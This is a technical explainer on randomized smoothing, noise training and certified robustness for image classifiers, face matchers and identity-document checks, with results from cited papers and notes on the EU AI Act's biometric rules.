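The procedure also sets p_B to 1 − p_A, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(p_A) but ignores how the remaining votes are split among the other labels. Suppose A has 45% of the votes and no other label has more than 5%. The theorem would give a radius of 0.76σ, but the procedure abstains because A has no majority. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) recovers some of the lost radius by using less conservative confidence intervals, without extra computation.

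### Why a half-space is the worst case

Suppose an attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image x. The noisy copies of the altered image form the same cloud, shifted by δ. The proof uses the worst-case base classifier, which gives A its required share of the original cloud but the smallest possible share of the shifted cloud.

1. This classifier can give other labels to a share 1 − p_A of the original cloud. It does the most damage if those errors lie where the shift raises the density of noisy copies most.
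2. Let t be a point's distance from x in the direction of δ. The shift multiplies the density there by exp((t‖δ‖ − ‖δ‖²/2)/σ²), which grows with t and depends on nothing else about the point.
3. The worst errors therefore fill everything beyond a certain value of t, namely σΦ⁻¹(p_A). This region is a half-space.
4. The shift moves the cloud towards the half-space by ‖δ‖, which leaves A with a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).
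5. That share stays above ½ as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

In the example with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, a perturbation of size 0.5 could at worst reduce A's share to 91%, one of size 1.0 to 63%, and one of size 1.16 to 50%.

This radius equals the distance that the half-space model gave for a linear classifier. That distance was only an estimate for real networks, but the radius is guaranteed for any base classifier because it applies to the vote rather than to the network's answer on a single image. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, since for any larger perturbation, some base classifier with the same vote shares on the original image would change its majority label.

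### How the number of votes limits the radius

Even if all n copies receive the same label, the true share might be slightly below 100%. With a failure probability of α, the confidence limit is α^(1/n), so the largest possible radius is

$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big)$$

For α = 0.001, this gives:

| Votes | Confidence limit if all agree | Largest radius | Largest radius at σ = 0.5 |
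|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

Collecting ten times as many votes raises the limit at the bottom of the table by only about half a σ, so an engineer has to use stronger noise to certify a large radius.

The number of votes also affects comparisons between papers. At σ = 1.0, a radius of 3.0 allows at most 3 dissenting votes in 10,000 but about 100 in 100,000, which is more than three times the share.

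### Prediction without a certificate

A system that needs only a label can use far fewer votes. Cohen and colleagues use a statistical test to compare the vote counts of the two leading labels, and the program abstains if chance could explain the gap. If 100 votes are split between two labels, the leading label needs at least 67 to pass the test at α = 0.001.

On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the program abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 votes per image, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. A prediction with 100 votes took 0.15 seconds, while a certificate took 110 seconds.

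An attacker's perturbation slightly smaller than R cannot make another label win, but it may bring the vote close enough to a tie that the program usually abstains. The operator therefore needs a safe procedure for images the program does not label, such as sending them to a person.

### Noise training or a denoiser

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the classifier labels most noisy copies correctly. A network trained on clean images usually cannot do this. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained theirs with noise augmentation, at the same σ they used for the vote.

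Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, left the classifier unchanged and put a denoiser, a second network that removes noise from images, in front of it. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and classifier together count as the base classifier. They trained the denoiser partly to restore the original pixels and partly to restore the label that the classifier gave to the clean image. The second aim normally requires the classifier's gradients. When these were unavailable, they used other networks' gradients instead, and they applied this version to four commercial image-recognition services.

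The table gives certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with at least the stated radius.

| Dataset and radius | Clean training only | Denoiser, no access to classifier | Denoiser, full access | Noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 7% | 45% | 56% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 3% | 20% | 41% | 45% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 0% | 13% | 19% | 21% |
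| ImageNet, 0.5 | 4% | 31% | 33% | 52% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 0% | 12% | 14% | 39% |
| ImageNet, 1.5 | 0% | 4% | 6% | 29% |

The denoiser came close to noise training on CIFAR-10 but fell far behind on ImageNet.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, got much better results by using a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate pictures by removing noise step by step, so their training already covers many noise strengths. A diffusion model expects a faded picture plus noise,

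$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,z$$

where z is standard Gaussian noise and α_t falls as the step number t rises. Smoothing adds noise without fading the picture. To convert one form into the other, the program finds the step at which σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t and multiplies the noisy image by √α_t. The model works with pixels from −1 to 1, so noise of σ = 0.5 on the usual scale becomes σ = 1. The matching step has α_t = 0.5, and the program multiplies the image by 0.71.

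The program then runs the denoiser only once. The usual repeated procedure adds fresh noise at each step and produces sharper pictures, but it tends to introduce details that may belong to another class. A single step gives a blurrier picture that is more faithful to the original. Training the denoiser on many noise strengths also raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.5, from 60.1% with a denoiser trained only at that strength to 72.3% with one trained on the full range.

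With this method, certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 reached 71.1%, compared with 49% for the original noise-trained ResNet-50. The denoiser does not explain the whole gain, because the new classifier was also much larger and trained on additional data.

Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) made a more even comparison in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*. They first trained a vision transformer to represent the same photograph similarly at neighbouring noise strengths, then fine-tuned it on labelled noisy images. They compared it with a diffusion denoiser followed by a classifier of the same size, using 10,000 votes for both.

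| Certified accuracy on ImageNet | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion denoiser | 61.0% | 41.4% | 28.0% | 21.2% | 3 min 52 s |
| Noise-trained transformer | 62.6% | 45.2% | 33.8% | 27.0% | 6 s |

Noise training therefore remains competitive, especially at large radii. A denoiser is most useful when the engineer cannot retrain the classifier or wants to use a very large existing one.

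The two methods can also be combined. Carlini and colleagues fine-tuned a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 images that they had added noise to and then denoised. This raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 55.7% to 63.8%, because the classifier learned to handle the denoiser's mistakes.

### Certified accuracy from 2019 to 2025

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) extended this fine-tuning in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. For each training image, they draw random noise, adjust it to raise the classifier's loss after denoising, and train the classifier on the denoised image. This exposes the classifier to more damaging denoising errors than random noise typically produces.

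The next table shows how certified accuracy on ImageNet has changed. The rows are from Cohen et al., Carlini et al., Lei et al. and Hedayatnia et al., in that order.

| Year and method | Test images | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, noise-trained ResNet-50 | 500 | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| 2022, diffusion denoiser | 1,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
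| 2025, noise-trained transformer (larger version) | 500 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% | – |
| 2025, denoiser with adjusted noise | 100 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

The last row has the highest figures, but they come from only 100 test images, so each figure has a margin of error of up to about 10 points either way. At radius 1.0, the method beat ordinary fine-tuning on denoised images by 5 points, a difference of 5 test images.

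Even the best of these methods fails to certify a correct answer for about a quarter of the images at radius 0.5. An attacker who spreads a perturbation of this size evenly over all 150,528 values in an ImageNet photograph changes each one by only 0.0013, or a third of a brightness step.

### One noise strength for every image

The table above also makes smoothing look better than it would be in use, because researchers choose the best σ separately for each radius. An operator normally has to choose one. These are the results of Carlini and colleagues at each noise strength:

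| σ | No attack | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros appear because 10,000 votes limit how large the radius can be. Without smoothing, the same classifier is 88.6% accurate on clean images. The weakest noise lowers that accuracy by about 6 points, and the strongest lowers it by almost 29.

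Different images tolerate different amounts of noise, so it may help to choose σ for each image. But the theorem assumes that σ stays the same when an attacker alters the image, and the alteration could change which σ is chosen. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) solves this by using a second smoothed classifier to choose σ. This classifier has its own certified radius, and the final radius is the smaller of the two. The failure probabilities of the two certificates add up, so each has to meet a stricter limit.

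| Certified accuracy on ImageNet | No attack | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 for every image | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 for every image | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| σ chosen for each image | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Choosing σ for each image gives some protection at every radius in the table, but at each radius one of the fixed values of σ does better. The comparison also slightly favours the new method, since Sun and colleagues fine-tuned its classifier but not the other two.

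### The cost of certification

Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images at 110 seconds each would take more than 1,500 hours on one graphics processor, according to *RRISE* (2026). Most studies therefore certify only a few hundred. Some denoising methods are much slower. Lei and colleagues measured over 52 minutes per image for a method that takes several denoising steps and repeats them for a second vote.

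Several papers from 2026 try to avoid most of the votes. *RRISE* trains another network to predict the outcome of the votes, then calibrates its predictions so that the radii hold with high probability. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes substitute certificates that take less computation. Their guarantees are "marginal", meaning that they hold on average over images rather than for each image, which makes them weaker when an attacker can choose which image to submit.

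Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replace the noisy copies with a formula. They approximate the network near the image by a linear function, calculate how noise would spread its class scores, and draw the votes from that distribution. The method needs no noise training, and on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi it was up to 494 times faster than ordinary smoothing. However, its confidence limit covers only the chance error in drawing the votes. The certificate also depends on how well the linear function matches the real network, and the match is likely to be worst under the strong noise that large radii require.

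### Classes that disappear

Smoothing can also affect accuracy very unequally across classes. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) reports class-by-class tests of networks trained with noise. At σ = 0.12, accuracy was 67% for cats, compared with 92% for the best class. With stronger noise, accuracy fell to 22% for cats but only to 68% for ships.

*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) traces this to the shape of the regions that the base classifier assigns to each class. If one class occupies a limited region surrounded by another, stronger noise pushes more copies of its images over the border, and the smoothed classifier assigns the class a smaller region. The earlier example of a ball of radius 5.71 around a CIFAR-10 photograph shows how suddenly this can happen. A class that fills the ball wins easily at σ = 0.1, but at σ = 0.11 the typical noise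 length is 6.1, so nearly all the copies land outside and the class loses even at the ball's centre.

To reduce such losses, *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) fine-tunes networks to raise certified accuracy for the class where it is lowest.

### What the certificate covers

A certificate means that the label is stable, not that it is correct. If the program certifies a received image with a radius of 1.16, and someone had altered the original by less than that, the original would have had the same label, but that label may be wrong for both images. With a failure probability of 0.1%, up to about 1 in every 1,000 certificates could also be invalid.

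The guarantee covers only changes that an attacker adds to the pixel values, and only up to a certain ℓ2 size. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, describes the guarantee in the same terms. Within an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, an attacker can turn one value from black to white, or change 1,000 values by 8 out of 255 brightness steps each. Brightening a whole ImageNet photograph by 5 steps is barely visible, but the change has an ℓ2 size of about 7.6, far outside every radius in the tables. The classifier may well handle this change correctly, but the certificate does not guarantee it.

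The usual ℓ∞ limit for ImageNet is 4/255 per value. By the same calculation, changing every value by that much gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of 6.1, about twice the largest radius that any of these methods certified. Physical changes can be larger still, which is why smoothing fails against printed eyeglass frames.

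## Face recognition: where noise training helps and where it fails

An image classifier picks a label from a fixed list, so a bank that used one to recognize customers would have to retrain it whenever someone opened an account. Because that is impractical, the bank uses a face matcher, which compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person. The people in the photographs are usually not in the training data. Noise can disrupt a matcher at several stages, and noise augmentation improves only the stages that the engineer retrains.

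### From photograph to decision

A typical system works in five steps:

1. A detector finds the face and its landmarks, such as the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth.
2. The program rotates, scales and crops the photograph so that the landmarks fall in standard positions. This step is called alignment. Kim, Jain and Liu (2022), in *AdaFace*, used five landmarks and crops of 112 × 112 pixels.
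3. A network turns the crop into a list of numbers z, the embedding.
4. The program compares two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles:

$$s = \frac{z_1\cdot z_2}{\|z_1\|\,\|z_2\|}$$

5. If s reaches a threshold t, the program accepts the pair as the same person.

During training, the network in step 3 is an ordinary classifier with one class for each person in the training set. After training, the engineer discards the class scores and uses the output of the layer before them as the embedding. Noise augmentation therefore works as it does for other classifiers, with the person's name as the label. It should teach the network to give a grainy photograph nearly the same embedding as a clean one, which is useful when a bank compares a dim selfie with a sharp passport picture.

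### False matches and false non-matches

A matcher can make two kinds of error. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of different-person pairs that it accepts, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of same-person pairs that it rejects:

$$\mathrm{FMR}(t) = \mathbb{P}(s \ge t \mid \text{different people}), \qquad \mathrm{FNMR}(t) = \mathbb{P}(s < t \mid \text{same person})$$

Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. The next table uses invented numbers to illustrate how noise affects this trade-off. On clean images, similarity scores are normally distributed, with mean 0.60 and standard deviation 0.10 for same-person pairs, and mean 0 and standard deviation 0.08 for different-person pairs.

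| Illustrative case | Threshold | FNMR | FMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.38 | 1.4% | 1 in a million |
| Noise lowers same-person similarity by 0.15 | 0.38 | 24% | 1 in a million |
| Same noise, but the operator lowers the threshold | 0.23 | 1.4% | 2,000 in a million |
| Noise also raises different-person similarity by 0.04 | 0.38 | 24% | 11 in a million |

In the second case, noise mainly inconveniences honest users. Lowering the threshold to help them makes false matches 2,000 times as common. The last case could arise if the network gives two photographs similar embeddings partly because both are grainy. Even this small shift makes false matches 11 times as common, because they come from the extreme tail of the distribution.

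Noise training helps a face matcher if it keeps similarity scores high for images of the same person, but harms it if the network learns to ignore the fine detail that separates similar people, such as siblings. An engineer therefore has to measure both the false match rate and the false non-match rate at the threshold in use.

### One face against a million

Unlocking a phone takes one comparison, between the face at the camera and the owner's stored embedding. This is verification. Identification searches a whole database for an unknown face. If the database holds N people, and the person is not among them, the chance of at least one false match is

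$$1 - (1 - \mathrm{FMR})^N$$

provided the comparisons are independent. These are illustrative figures for a database of one million faces:

| FMR per comparison | Expected false matches per search | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 63% |
| 2 in a million | 2 | 86% |
| 10 in a million | 10 | over 99.9% |

If the false match rate (FMR) rises from one to two in a million, verification accepts one more impostor per million impostor attempts. In a search against a million faces, the same rise adds one wrong name per search on average, or 1,000 a day for an agency that runs 1,000 searches a day.

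Common tests are far too small to detect such a change. The test for Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection of photographs of public figures, has 6,000 pairs, half of which show different people. A matcher with an FMR of one in a million has only a 0.3% chance of making any false match in those 3,000 pairs, and a matcher 100 times worse still has a 74% chance of making none. A result of no false matches therefore supports only an FMR below about 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Supporting an FMR below one in a million takes about 3 million independent pairs with no false matches.

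LFW barely separates good matchers, as the results of Kim and colleagues also show. Their method, AdaFace, scored 99.82% on LFW, and an older method, ArcFace, scored 99.83%. On IJB-C, a harder collection that includes low-quality video, AdaFace had an FNMR of 3.1% and ArcFace had one of 4.0% when the threshold was set to give an FMR of 1 in 10,000. That FMR is still 100 times higher than one in a million.

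### How much noise harms existing matchers

In *OODFace*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested 19 publicly available models on LFW and two other collections, using 20 corruptions at five severities. The Gaussian noise had the same strengths as in ImageNet-C, from σ = 0.08 to 0.38. The table gives LFW accuracy for four of the models, averaged over severities. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Clean | Gaussian noise | Salt-and-pepper noise | Defocus blur | JPEG | All 20 corruptions |
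|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 99.5% | 93.2% | 88.9% | 88.3% | 98.9% | 95.2% |
| AdaFace | 99.8% | 87.7% | 87.1% | 87.3% | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| TopoFR | 99.8% | 82.2% | 70.7% | 85.5% | 99.2% | 92.5% |
| SphereFace | 98.2% | 73.1% | 62.8% | 79.7% | 95.4% | 84.6% |

Noise reduced accuracy much more than compression did, and accuracy on clean images poorly predicted accuracy on noisy ones. TopoFR, one of the newest models, made about 80 times as many errors under Gaussian noise as on clean pairs. This figure is an average over all five noise strengths, including very heavy noise, although Kang and colleagues introduce it as the effect of "light" noise.

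The salt-and-pepper noise densities they report also look wrong. Densities of 0.01% to 0.5% would change only 1 to 63 pixels in a 112 × 112 crop. Changing so few pixels is unlikely to do more damage than strong Gaussian noise, so the true densities were probably 1% to 50%.

Kang and colleagues suggest that the models rely too heavily on high frequencies. If so, noise augmentation might help, since Yin and colleagues found that it makes ordinary classifiers less sensitive to high-frequency changes. The accuracy figures combine false matches with false non-matches, so they do not show whether noise mostly causes the models to reject honest users or to accept impostors.

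### When the system finds no face

For the publicly available models, the researchers aligned the faces before adding the corruption, so those tests leave out detection errors. The commercial services did their own detection and often reported finding no face. The table gives their results in Gaussian noise. The last column gives the calculated score for each service if its matcher never made a mistake.

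| Service | Images rejected | Accuracy on accepted images | Overall accuracy | Overall accuracy with a perfect matcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliyun | 89.96% | 99.17% | 9.95% | 10.04% |
| iFLYTEK | 71.75% | 91.65% | 25.89% | 28.25% |
| Tencent | 48.87% | 95.94% | 49.05% | 51.13% |

Retraining Aliyun's matcher on noisy faces could raise its overall accuracy by at most 0.09 points. An engineer would first have to stop the service from rejecting the images, either by training the detector on noise too or by relaxing a quality check. With salt-and-pepper noise, the service rejected every image.

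Aliyun's accuracy of 99.17% is high partly because it covers only the images Aliyun accepted, which were about a tenth of the total and probably the least noisy. It is therefore not comparable with ArcFace's 93.2%, which covers every image at every noise strength.

Kang and colleagues count each rejection as an error, which makes sense for a face-recognition door lock that fails to open in the snow. A bank, however, can ask the customer for another photograph, which is much safer than accepting an impostor. A detector that accepts more noisy faces also passes harder cases to the matcher, which could increase the number of false matches. The researchers chose the best threshold for each dataset, but an operator must set one in advance, so accuracy in use could be lower.

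### Defences that gained little

In *OODFace*, Kang and colleagues tested three ways of transforming the image before recognition and two kinds of adversarial training as defences, but not noise augmentation. One of the adversarial training methods, TRADES, penalises the network when its output differs between a clean image and an attacked one. The table compares versions of a network trained with the ordinary softmax loss.

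| Defence | Clean | Gaussian noise | Fog | All 20 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 81.8% | 90.4% | 91.2% |
| Fewer brightness levels | 99.5% | 81.7% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Random resizing and padding | 99.5% | 81.3% | 89.1% | 90.7% |
| JPEG compression | 99.5% | 80.6% | 89.7% | 90.9% |
| Adversarial training, TRADES | 90.7% | 79.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |
| Adversarial training, PGD | 90.9% | 71.4% | 57.7% | 78.6% |

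The transformations made almost no difference, and adversarial training made the matcher much worse. The adversarially trained matcher's steep losses in fog resemble those other groups found with ImageNet and CIFAR-10 classifiers.

The researchers also tried three restoration networks, which redraw a degraded face as a sharp one. On images with Gaussian noise, these raised average accuracy across the 19 models by about 9, 8 and 4 points. The weakest models gained most. With the restoration network GFPGAN, SphereFace gained 23.8 points, while AdaFace lost 0.5. All three networks lowered average accuracy on images with defocus blur. A restored face may look convincing but contain details the network invented, which is especially dangerous when those details are used to identify someone.

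GFPGAN restoration reportedly improves TopoFR's result under salt-and-pepper noise by 30.03 points, which would raise TopoFR's average from 70.70% to more than 100%. The reported restoration gains therefore cannot be averages over all five severities, and probably come from only one.

GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose model that accepts images and text, judged 98.98% of corrupted samples correctly. The result is promising, but the percentages for all four models of this type are consistent with a test of only 98 samples.

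### Faces that nobody could identify

Augmentation can remove so much of a face that neither a person nor a network could recognise it, but the network is still trained to match the image to the right person. Kim and colleagues argue that the network then learns to use other clues, such as clothing colour or image resolution, which lower the training loss but do not identify anyone.

How much harm these images do depends on the loss. Modern face networks use a margin loss, which makes the correct answer artificially harder to reach during training so that each person's embeddings form a tighter group. Let θ_j be the angle between the embedding and the weight vector for person j, and let y be the correct person. The loss is

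$$-\log\frac{e^{a}}{e^{a}+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

where s is here a fixed scale, set to 64. ArcFace uses a = s cos(θ_y + m), so the embedding has to be closer to the correct person by an angle m. AdaFace replaces this with

$$a = s\big(\cos(\theta_y - mq) - mq - m\big)$$

where q runs from −1 for a poor image to 1 for a good one. The program estimates q from the length of the embedding, compared with others in recent batches. This length had a correlation of 0.52 with a standard measure of image quality.

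The formula changes which images have the most influence on the weights. With m = 0.4, the margin multiplies the training signal by these amounts:

| Image | Easy, θ_y = 30° | Hard, θ_y = 90° |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality, q = −1 | 1.60 | 0.92 |
| Good quality, q = 1 | 0.25 | 0.92 |

The margin gives relatively more weight to hard images when their quality is good, because the model may learn something useful from them. It gives more weight to easy images when quality is poor, because a hard one may contain no identity information at all.

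Kim and colleagues compared AdaFace with CurricularFace, a loss that puts more emphasis on hard images as training goes on. They trained ResNet50 networks on 5.8 million faces with three kinds of augmentation:

- Cropping blacked out everything outside a random rectangle.
- Rescaling shrank the image and enlarged it again, which blurred it.
- Photometric jitter changed the hue, saturation and brightness.

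None of these adds random noise to the pixels. The high-quality score below is the average verification accuracy on five collections, and the low-quality score is the average of several identification measures on surveillance video.

| Loss | Probability of augmentation | High-quality score | Low-quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CurricularFace | 0 | 96.85 | 41.00 |
| | 0.2 | 96.75 | 40.84 |
| | 0.3 | 96.59 | 40.58 |
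| AdaFace | 0 | 96.72 | 40.95 |
| | 0.2 | 96.88 | 41.82 |
| | 0.3 | 96.78 | 41.93 |

Augmentation slightly lowered both of CurricularFace's scores and raised AdaFace's low-quality score by about one point. These differences are small, and the table does not show how much scores vary between training runs. But CurricularFace's scores fall steadily as augmentation increases, as expected if the explanation is correct. A check of 1,536 training images also supports the explanation. About 62% of the images with shorter embeddings had received at least one augmentation, compared with 38.5% of those with longer embeddings.

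Strong noise could make faces unidentifiable in the same way, so a loss designed for clean faces may not work when such noise is added to a matcher's training. AdaFace has an advantage on poor images, but in *OODFace* it was 5.5 points behind ArcFace with Gaussian noise, although the two models also had different network designs.

### Gait, blur and face morphs

Some of the closest recent evidence on noise training comes from gait recognition, which identifies people by how they walk. *RobustGait* (2025) added noise to video, extracted the walkers' silhouettes and mixed these imperfect silhouettes into the training data. The resulting models performed better on degraded video but lost a little accuracy on clean video. The benefit levelled off when 25–30% of the training data was noisy. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues found a similar levelling-off on CIFAR-10. Silhouettes contain no skin texture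 or fine facial detail for noise to obscure, so the best share of noisy training data may be different for face recognition.

*FaceMoE* (2026) presents a low-resolution face matcher that sends each image through whichever of its specialised subnetworks suit it. Mild blur hardly affected the matcher, but strong blur cut its accuracy on AgeDB-30, a test with large age differences, from 97.45% to 55.90%, not far above guessing. Strong blur had removed the features that distinguish one person from another, and neither specialised subnetworks nor any training can recover them.

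Noise causes a different problem in the detection of face morphs, which are photographs that blend two people's faces. If an official accepts a morph for a passport, both people may match the picture and be able to travel on it. A matcher that tolerates more variation could make this fraud easier, so border agencies need a separate detector for the faint traces that blending leaves.

*R-FLoRA* (2026) tested morph detectors on seven kinds of morph with added Gaussian noise, without retraining the detectors. The new detector kept its error low at signal-to-noise ratios of 30 and 20 decibels, but errors rose more clearly at 15 and 10. At 20 decibels, the image has 100 times the power of the noise. For an image with a root-mean-square brightness of 0.5, the noise then has σ = 0.05, which is weaker than the mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. At 10 decibels, σ is about 0.16. Training on noise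 might extend the range in which the detector works, but it could also make the detector less sensitive to the faint traces that reveal a morph.

### Printed eyeglass frames

An attacker can fool a face recogniser by changing one small area of a picture instead of faintly altering all of it. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested an attack that puts a computed pattern inside eyeglass frames covering 6.5% of a 224 × 224 image. They drew the frames on digital photographs instead of printing and wearing them, which makes the attack easier than it would be in reality.

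Their network was a classifier with a fixed set of ten celebrities, and it was 98.9% accurate on clean images. The attack succeeded if the network gave any wrong name. For a matcher, the equivalent would be a false non-match, such as failing to match a banned person to their watch-list photo. Impersonating a specific person is normally harder.

Wu and colleagues trained the network with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.25, 0.5 or 1 and applied randomised smoothing with 1,000 noisy copies per image. Accuracy fell below 20% even under fairly weak eyeglass attacks, and often to almost zero under strong ones. Adversarial training did somewhat better, but its most robust version was less than 40% accurate under strong attacks and less than 70% accurate on clean images.

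The same smoothed networks had coped well with faint changes to the whole image:

| Network | No attack | ℓ2 attack, size 1 | ℓ2 attack, size 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.9% | 70.9% | 3.2% |
| Smoothed, σ = 0.25 | 98.5% | 95.5% | 53.0% |
| Smoothed, σ = 0.5 | 97.7% | 93.6% | 71.7% |
| Smoothed, σ = 1 | 93.0% | 91.7% | 83.0% |

This attack took only 20 steps, so a stronger one might have lowered the scores. Even so, the contrast with the eyeglass attack is large, because the eyeglass attack makes much larger changes to the image. The frames cover about 3,260 pixels, or 9,780 colour values. Changing each value by 0.5 gives an ℓ2 size of 0.5 × √9,780, or about 49. With σ = 1 and 1,000 votes, smoothing can certify a radius of at most about 2.5. To stay within a radius of 3, the attacker could change each value in the frames by only 0.03, or about 8 brightness steps out of 255.

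The smoothing theorem still holds, but its guarantee does not cover changes this large. Ordinary noise training does not prepare the network for them either, because noise added independently to each pixel almost never pushes all the pixels in one area towards the same wrong answer.

Wu and colleagues got much better results by training on changes that resembled the attack. For each training image, their program slid a grey rectangle over the picture to find where it raised the loss most, then used PGD to compute a harmful pattern in that area. The rectangles covered about 10% of the image and were not shaped like glasses, but the trained network was far more robust to the frames than the smoothed or adversarially trained networks. It also resisted square stickers that covered 20% of the picture.

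### Unequal errors between groups of people

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 90% of different-person comparisons have a false match rate of 0.5 in a million and the other 10% have a rate of 5.5 in a million. The average is one in a million, but people in the smaller group face 11 times the risk of a false match.

Noise could widen such gaps. In dim light, a camera collects fewer photons from darker skin, so shot noise is larger relative to the signal. This follows from how shot noise arises, but the effect on error rates would depend on the camera, the lighting and the matcher. The *OODFace* accuracy figures above are averages over everyone in LFW, so they don't show differences between groups.

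Noise training could narrow the gap in error rates between groups if it mainly helps with the noisiest faces, or widen it if the detail hidden by noise matters more for some groups. To find out, an engineer has to compare each group's false match rate (FMR) and false non-match rate with and without noise training, at the threshold in use. Each group needs its own test pairs, so supporting an FMR below one in a million would take about 3 million pairs per group, or 30 million for ten groups.

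According to Recital 54 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, inaccurate remote identification can produce biased results and discrimination, particularly by age, ethnicity, race, sex or disability.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act puts its strictest technical requirements on AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must maintain an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. They must also make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults and, where appropriate, take measures against adversarial examples.

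Article 15 sets no maximum error rate and does not require noise training or any other specific method. It calls for the Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness. A provider could cite noise augmentation to help show compliance, but would still need evidence that the whole system works in its intended setting, including the detector, which Aliyun's results showed to be very important.

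The requirement does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for the class of systems that includes remote biometric identification. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

One-to-one verification is outside the Act's high-risk biometric class if its sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. The Act's preamble, published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes such systems because they probably have only a minor effect on fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Biometrics* page lists unlocking a phone and logging in to a bank account as examples outside the class, whereas searching a database for a burglary suspect's face from a security camera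 is inside it. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) notes that the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines on classification are not binding but will probably become a benchmark for regulators.

The legal boundary depends on whether people take part actively, not on how many faces the system searches. A camera that checks everyone entering a stadium against a list of banned people falls outside the class, according to the Commission, because visitors step in front of it to get in. Yet the system still compares each visitor with the whole list, so its false matches multiply as they do in a police search.

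## Identity documents: when noise hides the evidence of forgery

A bank that matches a selfie with the photograph on an identity card must also check that the card is genuine. Document-checking software usually recognises the type of document, reads its text, and decides whether someone has forged or altered it. The design that identifies the issuing country covers the whole card, but an altered date may affect only a few hundred pixels, so noise can hide the change while leaving the country easy to recognise.

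The formula that earlier gave the best possible error rate for two bird species also works here. The following numbers are invented, for a greyscale photograph in which the card is 1,000 pixels wide:

- Two card designs differ by 0.2 in brightness at 20,000 pixels.
- The strokes that turn a 3 into an 8 darken 20 pixels by 0.6.
- A pasted date leaves the background 0.01 lighter over 600 pixels.

| Decision | Error at σ = 0.02 | Error at σ = 0.1 | Error at σ = 0.5 |
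|---|---|---|---|
| Which card design? | almost none | almost none | almost none |
| 3 or 8? | almost none | almost none | 0.4% |
| Original or pasted date? | almost none | 11% | 40% |

A real classifier would do worse, because it isn't given the exact pattern to detect. Shrinking the image also makes the digits harder to read. If the card is only 224 pixels wide, the extra strokes of the 8 cover about one pixel, and the error at σ = 0.5 rises to 27%.

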